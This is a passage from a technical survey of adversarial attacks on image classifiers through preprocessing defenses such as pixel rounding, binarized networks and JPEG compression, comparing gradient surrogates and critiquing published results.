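Xu and colleagues did not recommend rounding as a defense by itself, noting that an attacker with a budget of about 0.5 could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The picture would look uniformly gray to a person but round to any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Instead, they proposed a detector that runs the classifier on the original picture and on several "squeezed" copies, some rounded and some smoothed with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. The detector scores each copy by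 summing the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's, which gives a number between 0 and 2. It rejects the picture if the largest score exceeds a threshold, set so that at most 5% of the clean training pictures exceed it.

The detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet when the attacks were not designed to evade it. It wrongly rejected 4% to 8% of clean images.

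### The adaptive attack of 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an earlier version of this system a year before the identity backward pass had a name. They minimized

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(f(x′), y)

where J is a penalty that falls when the classifier mislabels x′, and c sets its weight. They computed the gradient on the network without the rounding step, at the unrounded image x′. After every step they rounded a copy of the image and checked whether the network mislabeled it. They restarted the search from several random points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

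He et al. used a transfer attack with a success check, not an identity backward pass. They acknowledged that their method was weak because it relied on the optimizer "stumbling across images" that stayed adversarial after rounding.

It worked anyway. From 100 random test images per dataset they kept the correctly classified ones, and measured distortion as the Euclidean distance between original and altered image:

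| Data and bit depth | Attack success | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 bits (no reduction) | 100% | 1.38 |
| MNIST, 3 bits | 100% | 1.43 |
| MNIST, 2 bits | 99% | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 1 bit | 100% | 3.86 |
| CIFAR-10, no reduction | – | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 bits | 100% | 0.945 |

On MNIST, rounding to three bits or more barely increases the distortion an attacker needs. Even the distortion of 0.945 on CIFAR-10 seems to overstate the protection. He et al. also attacked the full detector, which uses 3-bit rounding and a median filter. They took gradients through only the plain and smoothed branches, but included the rounded branch when computing the score. All attacks succeeded, with an average distortion of 0.601. The average score was 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for unaltered images, so the network must have given nearly the same wrong answer with and without rounding. Most of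 these images would therefore have beaten rounding alone, with about a third less distortion than the attack designed to beat it.

He et al. also tried a method that gives the optimizer a real gradient. They replaced each pixel with a probability distribution over the allowed levels, drew quantized images from these distributions, and used Gumbel-Softmax to pass gradients to the probabilities. Every attack succeeded, but the average distortion on CIFAR-10 rose to 2.32. The method outputs images that are already rounded, and rounding the clean images to 3 bits moves them by 2.27 on average. An attacker could reduce the distortion afterwards by moving each pixel back toward its original value, stopping just before it would round to a different level.

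In response, Xu and colleagues ran He's attack on their own MNIST network, with a detection threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack succeeded on 68% of the images when any wrong label counted as a success, on 44% when the target was the next digit, and on 24% when the target was the least likely digit. When they clipped the perturbations to 0.3 per pixel, the success rate fell to 1% or less.

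The clipping result doesn't show what an attack designed for a per-pixel limit of 0.3 could achieve, because the attack minimized Euclidean distance without such a limit and its output was clipped only afterwards. The two papers also measured the size of the attacker's changes differently. To turn a black pixel white after 1-bit rounding, an attacker must raise it by 0.5. A per-pixel limit of 0.3 rules this out, but a Euclidean distance of 3.86 allows about 59 such changes among the 784 pixels.

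Xu and colleagues then made the cutoff random, with a standard deviation of 0.0625 around 0.5. This reduced the three success rates to about 17%, 16% and 8%. An attack that considered the cutoffs 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised them to 47%, 35% and 29%, though with larger changes to the images. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) got past the detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by increasing the strength of existing attacks, with little visible distortion.

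### Three-bit rounding on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues rounded ImageNet images to 3 bits and retrained the classifier on them. Their attacker knew the network's weights but not the preprocessing, so it computed gradients through the network without the rounding step, as in He's attack. Although this assumption favors the defense, they still called bit-depth reduction weak. They trusted their randomized transformations more.

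Athalye and colleagues' white-box attack reduced accuracy to 0% on the strongest of Guo's five transformations, with a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.05. Their attacks also produced the chosen wrong label every time. They gave no separate figure for the identity attack on bit-depth reduction, so the later test by Qiu and colleagues is more specific evidence.

### Binary networks that seemed robust

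A network's weights are constants during an attack, so a network with binary weights and ordinary activations is still differentiable with respect to its input. Backpropagation returns the exact gradient without a straight-through estimator. Rounded activations do block the gradient, so the attacker has to use a surrogate, usually the one used to train the network.

In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) used 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255 to attack ordinary and binary networks on CIFAR-10. The ordinary networks kept almost no accuracy, but a VGG-16 network with binary weights kept 47% accuracy, and one with binary weights and activations kept 78%. With 20 random restarts, the attack reduced the latter's accuracy only to 59%. Some researchers had taken results like these as evidence that binary networks resist attack.

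More iterations did not improve the white-box attack, and adversarial examples from an ordinary network with the same architecture did better. Both are warning signs of gradient masking.

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017), Galloway, Taylor and Moussa had already suspected masking in their own binary networks. The logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities, were about four times larger than in full-precision networks, because weights of +1 and −1 are much larger than typical trained weights. The gradients were also discontinuous, which they considered the harder problem to overcome.

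### Why the training gradient can fail an attacker

A straight-through estimator that trains a network well can still give a poor attack gradient on the finished network. One reason is that the saturated estimator passes no gradient through a neuron whose input is below −1 or above 1. For example, a neuron might add up 576 inputs of +1 or −1 (a 3 × 3 patch across 64 channels). If the signs are random, the sum has a standard deviation of 24 and falls between −1 and 1 only about 3% of the time. Networks usually rescale these sums to a standard deviation of about 1, which raises the share to 68%. Even then, if the layers are independent, only about 2% of the paths through ten such layers remain open for a given image. An attacker has only one image, while training combines the gradients of thousands, and a neuron that blocks the gradient for one image will pass it for another.

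Surrogate errors also accumulate from layer to layer, as Bengio and colleagues warned.

Large logits cause a different problem, which also affects networks with ordinary activations. For the usual loss function, the gradient at the input is

∂L/∂x = (p − y) · J

where p is the vector of class probabilities, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. Gupta and Ajanthan call p − y the error signal. With two classes and a lead of 5 for the correct logit, the error signal is about 0.007. If all logits are four times larger, the lead is 20 and the error signal is 2 × 10⁻⁹.

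PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny value is harmless if the computer stores it accurately. But in single-precision arithmetic, a logit lead of about 17 rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1. Its entry in the error signal is then 0, so the gradient no longer includes a term for lowering that logit. With a lead of around 100, the other entries round to 0 as well. Defensive distillation caused the same numerical problem.

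This hardly matters in training, because a network has little left to learn from an image it classifies correctly with near certainty, but an attacker needs a gradient on those images.

### Rescaling the logits

Gupta and Ajanthan multiply all logits by a positive number β before computing the probabilities. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network's label never changes. The gradient becomes

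∂L/∂x = β · (p(β) − y) · J

The error signal vanishes if β is very large, and the whole gradient vanishes if β is 0. The paper gives two ways to choose a value in between.

In Network Jacobian Scaling, β is 1 divided by the average singular value of J, which measures how strongly the network amplifies small changes in the input. They estimate this average from 100 test images. They then lower β if necessary, so that the correct class's probability stays at least ρ = 0.01 below 1. With d classes and a gap γ between the highest and lowest logit, this is certain to hold if

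β < −log( ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ)) ) / γ

For ten classes the numerator is 6.8, so a gap of 40 requires β below 0.17.

Hessian Norm Scaling selects β for each image from 100 values, keeping the one for which the gradient changes most when the input changes slightly. Both methods add little computing time. A one-step attack took 0.015 seconds per image without scaling, 0.016 with the first method and 0.093 with Hessian Norm Scaling.

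The table shows accuracy under PGD before and after the first method:

| Network | Rounded to binary | No attack | Ordinary PGD | PGD with scaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Nothing | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | Nothing | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | Weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 0.00% |
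| VGG-16 | Weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 0.01% |

For the ResNet-18 with binary weights, the diagnosis is convincing. The average singular value of J was 35, against 8 for the ordinary network. Gupta and Ajanthan also measured the length of the gradient's sign vector on 500 correctly classified images. The sign vector of a gradient without zeros has a length of about 55 here, and the average was 44. If every gradient either was all zeros or had no zeros, PGD had no gradient to follow on about a fifth of the images, which is roughly the share on which it failed.

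This account fits the fully binary ResNet-18 less well, because its gradients contained almost no zeros even before scaling. Scaling can help in another way when there are more than two classes. With large logits, nearly all the remaining probability belongs to one competing class, and the gradient pushes toward that class alone. Smaller logits give the other classes some weight, which changes the gradient's direction.

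The scaled attack still used the coarse gradient from the straight-through estimator, so blocked neurons and accumulated errors cannot have been the main obstacle in these networks. They did make a single-step attack with scaled logits less effective. It left the fully binary ResNet-18 and VGG-16 with 19% and 16% accuracy, compared with 3% and 4% when only the weights were binary. The difference disappeared with twenty steps. Two other fully binary networks, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, had less than 1% accuracy even under ordinary PGD.

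Results from other attacks support the same explanation. A loss function that depends only on ratios of logit differences, and so ignores their scale, reduced the binary-weight ResNet-18's accuracy from 27% to 0% without requiring a choice of β. The fully binary version kept 4.6% accuracy under this attack and 21% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Gupta and Ajanthan also compared their method with a combinatorial attack designed for quantized networks, which is fast enough only for small ones. On a five-layer MNIST network, scaled PGD changed more labels at every budget.

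Binary networks for ImageNet usually keep their first and last layers in full precision and include learned scaling factors. Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking in these networks, and ordinary PGD succeeded completely.

Scaling does not defeat networks that are robust for other reasons. After adversarial training, a ResNet-18 with binary weights kept 40.7% accuracy under the best scaled attack and 41.3% under ordinary PGD. The full-precision network kept 47.2%, so binarization made the network slightly less robust. Gupta and Ajanthan tested only binary quantized networks, but they expect the same results from networks with more bits.

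### Conflicting results on quantized networks

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) found no apparent robustness from rounded weights, and attributed gradient masking to rounded activations and the straight-through estimator. The evidence came from comparing a gradient attack with ZOO, which estimates slopes by finite differences. On fully quantized networks, ZOO failed more often than the gradient attack, but when it succeeded, its adversarial examples were much closer to the original image. So the gradient attack had missed nearby adversarial examples. ZOO's frequent failures are unsurprising, since a small change to one pixel often changes no rounded activation.

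The two groups may disagree about weights because they trained their networks differently. If large logits cause the masking, a network with binary weights shows it only when nothing in its design keeps the logits small. Gupta and Ajanthan's ImageNet result gives some support to this explanation.

The wider literature is similarly divided. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for binary networks, cites one group that found quantized networks easier to attack than full-precision ones, especially above 3 bits, and another that found binary networks resilient. Much of this evidence is hard to interpret because the success of a fixed gradient attack depends on the scale of a network's logits as well as its robustness.

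Galloway and colleagues rounded the weights of one layer at random in one of their networks, and that network held up well against iterative attacks. They explained that an attack with n steps in effect attacks n different networks. An attacker can counter this with expectation over transformation, and *ARBiBench* describes the apparent robustness from this randomness as fake.

Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan built a defense on the supposed robustness of low-precision networks. Their defense, *EMPIR* (2020), combines these networks with full-precision ones, which are more accurate on clean images, and either averages their outputs or takes a vote. The researchers reported significantly better robustness on three image datasets under four attacks, with no loss of clean accuracy. According to Gupta and Ajanthan, Tramèr and colleagues broke the defense the same year with a minor change to the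 attack's loss function. This suggests that the original attacks optimized the wrong quantity, and leaves little reason to credit low precision with the reported gains.

### Saving the adversarial image

An attack computes pixel values as decimals, but common image formats store each color value as a whole number, usually from 0 to 255. The attacker has to round a value of 102.4 to 102 or 103 before sending the image.

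Rounding pixel values does not change the output of some attacks. PGD with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, started from the unaltered image, produces only whole numbers on the 0–255 scale. A random start or a step size of 0.01 (2.55/255) produces decimals, but every pixel that reaches the edge of the budget returns to a whole number.

Rounding can do more harm to attacks that look for the smallest possible change. The original pixel value is a whole number in the middle of its rounding cell, so rounding to the nearest whole number erases any change smaller than half a level. The averaging argument for coarse rounding does not apply here because it assumes that pixel values are spread evenly over their cells.

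Xu and colleagues converted all their adversarial images to 8 bits before counting successes. On ImageNet, the images from one Carlini–Wagner attack differed from the originals by a root-mean-square 0.44 levels, and 32% of the pixels changed. That attack succeeded 90% of the time, while the iterated sign attack, which changed almost every pixel, succeeded every time. Xu and colleagues did not report success rates before rounding, so causes other than rounding may explain some of the 10% of attempts that failed.

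*DMS* (2024) reports that attacks succeed much less often once images are saved, and considers the problem most serious for transfer attacks, which are prepared on one network and used against another. It proposes rounding each decimal in the direction of the gradient. If an attack has raised a pixel from 100 to 102.4 and the gradient is still positive, this rule gives 103, while rounding to the nearest value or cutting off the decimals gives 102. A variant changes only a share of the pixels, for example 20%, chosen by how much each contributes to the loss. In tests with fourteen attacks and ten networks, these rules preserved attack success better than rounding to the nearest value, always rounding down or always rounding up.

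Part of this advantage comes from a larger perturbation. If the fractional parts of the pixel values are evenly spread, rounding to the nearest value has an average error of zero, while the gradient rule moves each pixel an extra half level on average in the direction that raises the loss. This adds about 6% to a perturbation of 8 levels and 50% to a perturbation of 1 level. The result still stays within the budget if ε is a whole number of levels. With ε = 0.031, or 7.9 levels, the attacker has to check that no pixel has moved by 8.

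An attacker can also treat the file format as a preprocessor that rounds pixel values with Δ = 1/255, and attack through it with an identity backward pass. The attacker saves the rounded image at the end and counts the attack as successful only if the network mislabels the saved image.

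## JPEG compression

JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of wave patterns in small blocks of the picture instead of the pixel values. Several groups proposed it as a defense because it discards detail that people hardly notice, and adversarial perturbations are this kind of detail. JPEG is easier for an attacker to analyze than most preprocessors because every step except rounding and some clipping has a usable exact derivative.

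### The codec step by step

In 2017, Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, wrote out the codec (the encoder and decoder together) as a chain of operations that machine-learning libraries can differentiate:

1. The encoder converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into a brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two color values, Cb and Cr. Brightness is also called luminance, and color chrominance or chroma.
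2. It averages Cb and Cr over squares of 2 × 2 pixels, because people see color less sharply than brightness. This is chroma subsampling.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform, which writes a block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform one to a fine checkerboard.
4. It divides each of the 64 coefficients by its own quantization step, taken from a table Q, and rounds the result to a whole number.
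5. The decoder multiplies by Q again, inverts the cosine transform, spreads the averaged colors back over their squares, and returns to red, green and blue.

A real decoder also clips any value outside the range from 0 to 255, a step that Shin and Song left out. (The real encoder packs the whole numbers into a compact file too, but unpacking restores them exactly.)

For a block B, the coefficient of pattern (u, v) is

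C(u,v) = ¼ · k(u) · k(v) · Σ B(x,y) · cos((2x+1)uπ/16) · cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

where x and y run from 0 to 7, k(0) = 1/√2, and k is 1 otherwise. C(0,0) is eight times the average of the block.

The entries in the standard luminance table range from 10 to 121 and mostly grow with frequency. The entry is 16 for the uniform pattern and 99 for the finest checkerboard. Users choose a quality q. Below 50, the codec multiplies the table by 50/q, so quality 25 doubles these two entries to 32 and 198. From 50 upwards, it multiplies the table by 2 − q/50, so quality 75 halves the standard entries.

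If every pixel in a block has brightness 140, the encoder first subtracts 128, which leaves 12, so C(0,0) is 96. At quality 25 this is exactly three steps of 32, so the decoder returns the block unchanged. If an attacker brightens the block by 1, C(0,0) becomes 104, which still rounds to three steps, and the decoder returns 140 again. If the attacker brightens it by 3, C(0,0) becomes 120, which rounds to four steps, and the decoder returns 144. For flat areas, JPEG at this quality therefore does the same as rounding pixels with a quantization step of 4/255.

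### Where to put the identity

An attacker can treat the whole codec as the identity in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues did, or only the rounding in step 4. The second option looks more precise, since it keeps the exact derivatives of everything else. Without subsampling and clipping, however, the two are the same. Write M for the color conversion, D for the cosine transform and Q for multiplication by the table. Leaving out constant shifts, the codec is

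g(x) = M⁻¹ D⁻¹ Q · round( Q⁻¹ D M x )

If the derivative of the rounding is set to 1, the derivative of g becomes

M⁻¹ D⁻¹ Q · Q⁻¹ D M = identity

If the backward pass treats rounding as the identity, each decoder step cancels the matching encoder step. The quality setting cancels too, so the backward pass through JPEG contains no information about which frequencies survive compression. Quality affects the gradient only through the forward pass, because the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the compressed image.

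Chroma subsampling breaks the cancellation, because the decoder can't recover the four color values from their average. *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), which builds on Shin and Song's codec to design better tables, implements the step as average pooling followed by bilinear interpolation. Both are linear and have exact derivatives. Suppose instead that the decoder copies each average to its four pixels, and that the classifier's gradient is 1 for the red value of one pixel and 0 for everything else in the square. With an identity backward pass around the whole codec, the attacker would raise only that red value. The exact derivative of the subsampling gives (0.47, 0.44, 0.09) for red, green and blue at that pixel and (0.18, −0.15, −0.03) at each of its three neighbors. The attacker should therefore brighten the pixel in all three colors and make its neighbors redder, since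 the codec will not keep a color difference between them.

Clipping affects the gradient in very bright and very dark parts of an image. If the decoder computes 262 and returns 255, a small change to the computed value doesn't change the output, so the exact derivative is 0. An identity backward pass for the whole codec still passes the gradient through.

### Coefficients that the attacker cannot move

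The identity assumes that every wave pattern survives compression on average. This is roughly true of patterns with small steps, but not of those with large ones. At quality 25, the finest luminance pattern has a step of 198. If its coefficient is 0, the attacker must shift it by at least 99 before the rounded value changes. With ε = 8/255, brightness can change by at most 8 at each pixel, and the best the attacker can do is match the sign of the pattern everywhere:

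8 · ¼ · ( Σ |cos((2x+1)·7π/16)| )² = 2 · 5.126² ≈ 53

JPEG removes this pattern completely, even if the attacker uses the block's entire budget of 8/255 on it. The budget would have to be about 15/255 for any of the pattern to survive. For the uniform pattern, a budget of 8/255 shifts the coefficient by 64, which is two quantization steps.

By the same calculation, 35 of the 64 luminance coefficients can't leave zero at quality 25 and ε = 8/255. The averaging argument for coarse pixel rounding does not help here, because in most photographs the fine-pattern coefficients cluster around zero.

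An identity backward pass overstates the effect of patterns that the codec erases. It keeps their full gradient at every step, so PGD uses part of each pixel's perturbation budget on them. The attack can still succeed with the rest of the budget.

### Smooth curves in place of rounding

Shin and Song replaced rounding with a cubic curve. Writing ⌊x⌉ for the nearest whole number, their surrogate is

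s(x) = ⌊x⌉ + (x − ⌊x⌉)³

Its slope is 3(x − ⌊x⌉)², which is 0 at whole numbers and 0.75 halfway between them. Across one rounding cell, the curve rises from 0.125 below the whole number to 0.125 above it, so its average slope is only 0.25. The remaining rise of 0.75 is a jump at the cell boundary, which backpropagation leaves out of the gradient. The small average slope doesn't itself harm an attack that uses only the gradient's signs, but the attack is affected by how the curve weights the coefficients relative to each other.

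The rounding approximation has a larger slope for coefficients close to a rounding boundary, where a small push changes the rounded value. A coefficient of 60 with a step of 198 is 0.30 of a step from zero and gets a slope of 0.28. The attacker needs to raise it by 39 to change its rounded value, which is possible with ε = 8/255. A coefficient of 0 with the same step correctly gets a slope of 0.

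However, the cubic is flat around zero for any step size, so it also gives little gradient to coefficients that the attacker could easily move. The luminance pattern with table entry 11 has a step of 22 at quality 25. If its coefficient is 2, a shift of 9 is enough to reach the rounding threshold, and the budget allows up to 58. Yet the cubic's slope there is 0.025, about a tenth of its slope in the hard case at 60.

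Other groups proposed different curves, usually for training networks and not for attacks. Korus and Memon (2018), in *Content Authentication for Neural Imaging Pipelines*, needed to train a camera's image processing and a forgery detector together, with compression in between. Their sine surrogate is

s(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π)

The sine approximation has no jumps, and its slope of 1 − cos(2πx) averages exactly 1, but it is less accurate than the cubic. Near a rounding boundary, the sine is off by almost half a step, while the cubic is never off by more than an eighth of a step.

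*Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) uses the first terms of the Fourier series of the rounding function, ten of them in the version that others later tested. More terms bring the values closer to true rounding, but the slope becomes

sin(21πt) / sin(πt), with t = x − ½

which swings between positive and negative and has the wrong sign for 48% of all inputs. The curve has the same defect as the fast ripple discussed earlier: accurate values and a useless derivative.

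*JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (Salamah, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a weighted average of all the quantization levels, in which a level at distance r from the coefficient has a weight proportional to e^(−αr²). A large α makes this almost a hard step, and the paper uses α = 5 for most of its datasets. The network keeps this soft version when it classifies, so an attacker can compute the exact derivative and doesn't need to substitute an approximation.

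| Surrogate | Slope at a whole number | Slope halfway | Average slope | Jump that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Cubic | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Sine | 0 | 2 | 1 | none |
| Fourier series, ten terms | 1 | 21 | 1 | none |
| Weighted average, α = 5, step 1 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 1 | none |

### Known and unknown quality

Shin and Song attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They used the cubic codec in both the forward and backward passes to compute the attack, then tested the resulting pictures with a real JPEG encoder. Using a surrogate in the forward pass is usually a mistake, but this one is close enough to the real codec to be harmless at moderate qualities. JPEG alone lowered the classifier's accuracy on unattacked pictures from 70.7% without compression to 60.2% at quality 25.

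For the hardest test, each picture had one particular wrong label among the 1,000 classes as its target. With ten steps and ε = 7/255, the attacks succeeded this often:

| Attack computed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

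Including JPEG compression in the attack raises its success rate at quality 25 from 0.1% to 69.1%. Shin and Song describe this as a factor of 691, but the factor means little because 0.1% is a single image.

An attack computed for one quality works badly at others, even milder ones, because the rounding boundaries lie in different places. For example, an attacker might raise the coefficient of the earlier pattern, with table entry 11, from 10 to 12. At quality 25 the step is 22, so the rounded value jumps from 0 to 22. At quality 50, which compresses less, the step is 11, so both 10 and 12 round to 11 and the change disappears. In another of their tests, at ε = 9/255, an attack computed for quality 75 succeeded 94.6% of the time at that quality but only 6.0% of the time at quality 50.

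To cover several qualities, Shin and Song added up the gradients of four models, one for each quality and one without JPEG. Each gradient has the weight

1 − e^(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Lⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the loss of model i. If the four losses are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weights are 0.97, 0.91, 0.76 and 0.36, so the attack concentrates on the models that it has not yet fooled. (This is the rule for attacks that accept any wrong label.) The combination isn't perfectly balanced, since the cubic shrinks the gradients that pass through it and the gradient of the model without JPEG keeps its full size.

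In the table, the combined attack beats the specialized one even at quality 25, perhaps because the other models supply gradients for coefficients where the cubic is flat. The specialized attack did better at quality 25 when any wrong label counted and ε was 1/255, cutting accuracy to 12.9%, compared with 27.9% for the combined attack. With ε = 3/255, the combined attack left accuracy between 1.0% and 10.6% across the four settings.

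Drawing a random JPEG quality at every step serves the same purpose as adding up models. *TAFIM* (Aneja, Markhasin and Nießner, 2021) did this to protect portraits, drawing qualities between 1 and 99. It trained a network to add a faint perturbation to a photograph so that face-editing software returns a plain white picture instead of the edit. A version trained only at quality 80 did worse when tested at quality 30, and the version trained with random qualities also withstood two compressions in a row.

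They also compared rounding surrogates. The sine gave the best protection, followed closely by a variant that used true rounding in the forward pass and the sine's derivative in the backward pass. Both did better than the cubic. The identity baseline also did worse than the sine, but this is little evidence about the identity backward pass, because they define the baseline as x := x, which removes rounding from the forward pass during training too.

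In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025) add a differentiable codec to the Carlini–Wagner attack. They send the target system one query per picture to find which compression quality to aim for, instead of covering all of them. With the codec fixed at one level, the attack succeeded 66% of the time at quality 80 but only 13% at quality 70 and 12% at quality 90. With the search, it succeeded 64% to 66% of the time at all three. The average distortion rose from 0.068 to 0.121, so part of the gain came from larger changes to the pictures. They expect the search to be faster than an ensemble but have not compared their running times.

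### Which derivative works best

Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable JPEG*, noticed that earlier differentiable codecs left out several details of standard JPEG. The real codec rounds down the scale factor and the table entries, keeps each entry between 1 and 255, and clips the decoded picture. The limit of 255 matters most at low quality. At quality 1, Shin and Song's rule multiplies the table by 50, giving steps of 800 for the uniform pattern and 4,950 for the finest one, whereas all 64 steps are 255 in the real codec.

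Reich and colleagues modeled all of these details with smooth approximations. For clipping, they used a slope of 0.001 outside the allowed range so that the gradient is never zero there. They also built a straight-through version, which uses the true rounding and clipping in the forward pass and the derivatives of the approximations in the backward pass. Its output matched that of a standard JPEG program more closely than the best earlier method's output did, by 3.47 decibels on average and 9.51 decibels at strong compression, which correspond to squared errors roughly 2 and 9 times smaller.

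That helps anyone who wants to train a network through JPEG or adjust JPEG's quantization table by gradient descent. An attacker gains less from it, because BPDA already runs the actual JPEG program in the forward pass.

Attack results in Reich (2023), in *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*, a master's thesis on the same method, confirm that the backward pass matters more. Reich attacked a ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with ten gradient-sign steps and ε = 3/255, and averaged the accuracy over all qualities from 1 to 99. In the following table the codec is always the improved one, and only the treatment of rounding changes:

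| Derivative used for rounding | Rounding in the forward pass | Accuracy, qualities 1–99 | Accuracy, qualities 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 66.8% | 33.4% |
| Fourier series | smooth | 39.5% | 20.2% |
| Constant slope of 0.1 | nearly exact | 25.7% | 22.4% |
| Constant slope of 1 | exact | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| Hyperbolic tangent | smooth | 22.5% | 15.2% |
| Steep sigmoid | smooth | 20.3% | 6.3% |
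| Cubic | nearly exact | 14.4% | 8.0% |
| Cubic | exact | 15.0% | 8.4% |

The constant slope of 1 is the plain straight-through estimator, and the cubic beats it by ten points with the same forward pass. (Reich compares its 25.3% with 7.2%, but the 7.2% comes from a test with ε = 9/255. The figure for the same budget is 15.0%. That the 25.3% really belongs to ε = 3/255 is plausible because a constant slope of 0.1, which gives nearly the same signs, led to almost the same accuracy.)

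The gap is widest relative to the remaining accuracy at qualities 1 to 10, where the steps are largest and the attacker can move the fewest coefficients. This fits the argument that the identity wastes its budget on patterns the codec erases. The steep sigmoid's results also fit it. Its slope is practically zero except right next to a boundary, and it is the best surrogate at the lowest qualities, where only coefficients next to a boundary can cross. At higher qualities, where the attacker can move many more coefficients, the sigmoid does worse than the cubic. The Fourier series, which has the wrong sign almost half the time, is the worst overall.

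In the same test, attacks through Shin and Song's original codec, which has none of the added details, left 15.1% accuracy, compared with 14.4% for the improved codec and 15.0% for its straight-through version. The added details hardly helped the attack, and neither did an exact forward pass. Shin and Song's codec was clearly less effective only at qualities of about 1 to 3, where its table is badly wrong.

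An efficient surrogate matters more when an attack takes only ten small steps than when it takes more. Yao and colleagues found that the identity worked best on JPEG, but their comparison did not include the cubic surrogate. *DRIFT* tested BPDA combined with EOT, using 40 steps and ε = 4/255, against JPEG in front of four ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy fell to 0% on all four under both PGD and AutoAttack, whereas PGD attacks that ignored the compression left it between 19% and 41%. JPEG is deterministic, so EOT's averaging cannot have contributed, and BPDA alone must account for the difference. The percentages suggest a test set of only 189 images, which is still enough to rule out a true accuracy above about 2% under these attacks.

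Judging by the clean accuracies, this test used quality 50. The quantization steps and the budget are both half those in the earlier example, so the attack still can't move the same 35 luminance coefficients from zero. Changing the remaining coefficients was enough to fool the classifiers on every picture.

### Perturbations that have to survive an upload

JPEG compression also interferes with perturbations that people add to protect their own pictures, because social networks compress uploads. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) handles this with a model trained to imitate a social network's image processing. The model infers suitable quality settings from data and contains a differentiable JPEG layer that replaces rounding with a cubic or Fourier curve.

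Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) designed *MetaCloak-JPEG* to stop strangers from making fake pictures of a person with DreamBooth, a method that teaches an image generator someone's face from four to eight photographs. Their perturbation raises the generator's training error on the protected photographs. To make it survive compression, they use a JPEG layer that applies true rounding in the forward pass and replaces it with the identity in the backward pass, with ε = 8/255 and 200 steps. They gradually lower the minimum JPEG quality from 95 to 50 during the first half of the process, because they found that starting at 50 made the gradients too noisy.

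Fardin and colleagues claim to be the first to apply the straight-through estimator to the whole JPEG pipeline for adversarial perturbations, and the first to make perturbations withstand JPEG by sending gradients through the codec. Earlier work contradicts both claims. Athalye and colleagues attacked JPEG with an identity backward pass in 2018, and a tutorial for the advertorch toolbox does the same. Reich and colleagues, whose work Fardin and colleagues cite as image-quality research, attacked classifiers through a straight-through JPEG codec. Reich's thesis also lists older uses outside adversarial attacks, including a method that treats the true compression error as constant noise added to the picture, which amounts to an identity backward pass around the whole codec. Shin and Song sent gradients through a differentiable codec in 2017, and Aneja and colleagues had also done so before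 Fardin and colleagues, to protect faces.

Fardin and colleagues say their estimator gives the optimizer information about which frequencies survive compression. But the steps they list don't include chroma subsampling, so the steps' derivatives cancel and the backward pass through their JPEG layer is the identity, which treats all frequencies alike. They also measured gradients of about 10⁹ at quality 90 and 10⁴ at quality 50, and attribute the drop to stronger quantization. But the layer's derivative is the same at every quality, so the drop must come from how the generator responds to the compressed picture. Their perturbations may still have shifted toward coarser patterns, as they report, because the generator's gradient is computed on pictures that have lost most of their fine detail. They have not run the comparison that would isolate the estimator's contribution.

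The results are preliminary. On four face pictures, the generator's error was higher with the new method than with PhotoGuard, an older protection method, at all nine JPEG qualities tested, by 0.125 on average. Each figure averages eight random draws with standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.18, so most of the differences at a single quality are only about twice their standard error. At quality 60, the difference is 0.016. The comparison also favors the new method because it directly maximizes the error being compared, while PhotoGuard disturbs a different part of the generator. At five of the nine qualities, the error was lower for PhotoGuard-protected pictures than for unprotected ones. Fardin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether a higher error prevents DreamBooth from producing a good likeness.

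## Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding turns each brightness value into several bits, and the classifier learns from these bits instead of pixels. Because the output has more values than the input, an attacker can't simply try the identity as the derivative, as they can with a JPEG codec, which returns a picture. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy et al., 2018) proposed the method as a defense and reported that, combined with adversarial training, it raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%.

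### The code and its purpose

With l levels, bit k of the code for a brightness x is

τₖ(x) = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

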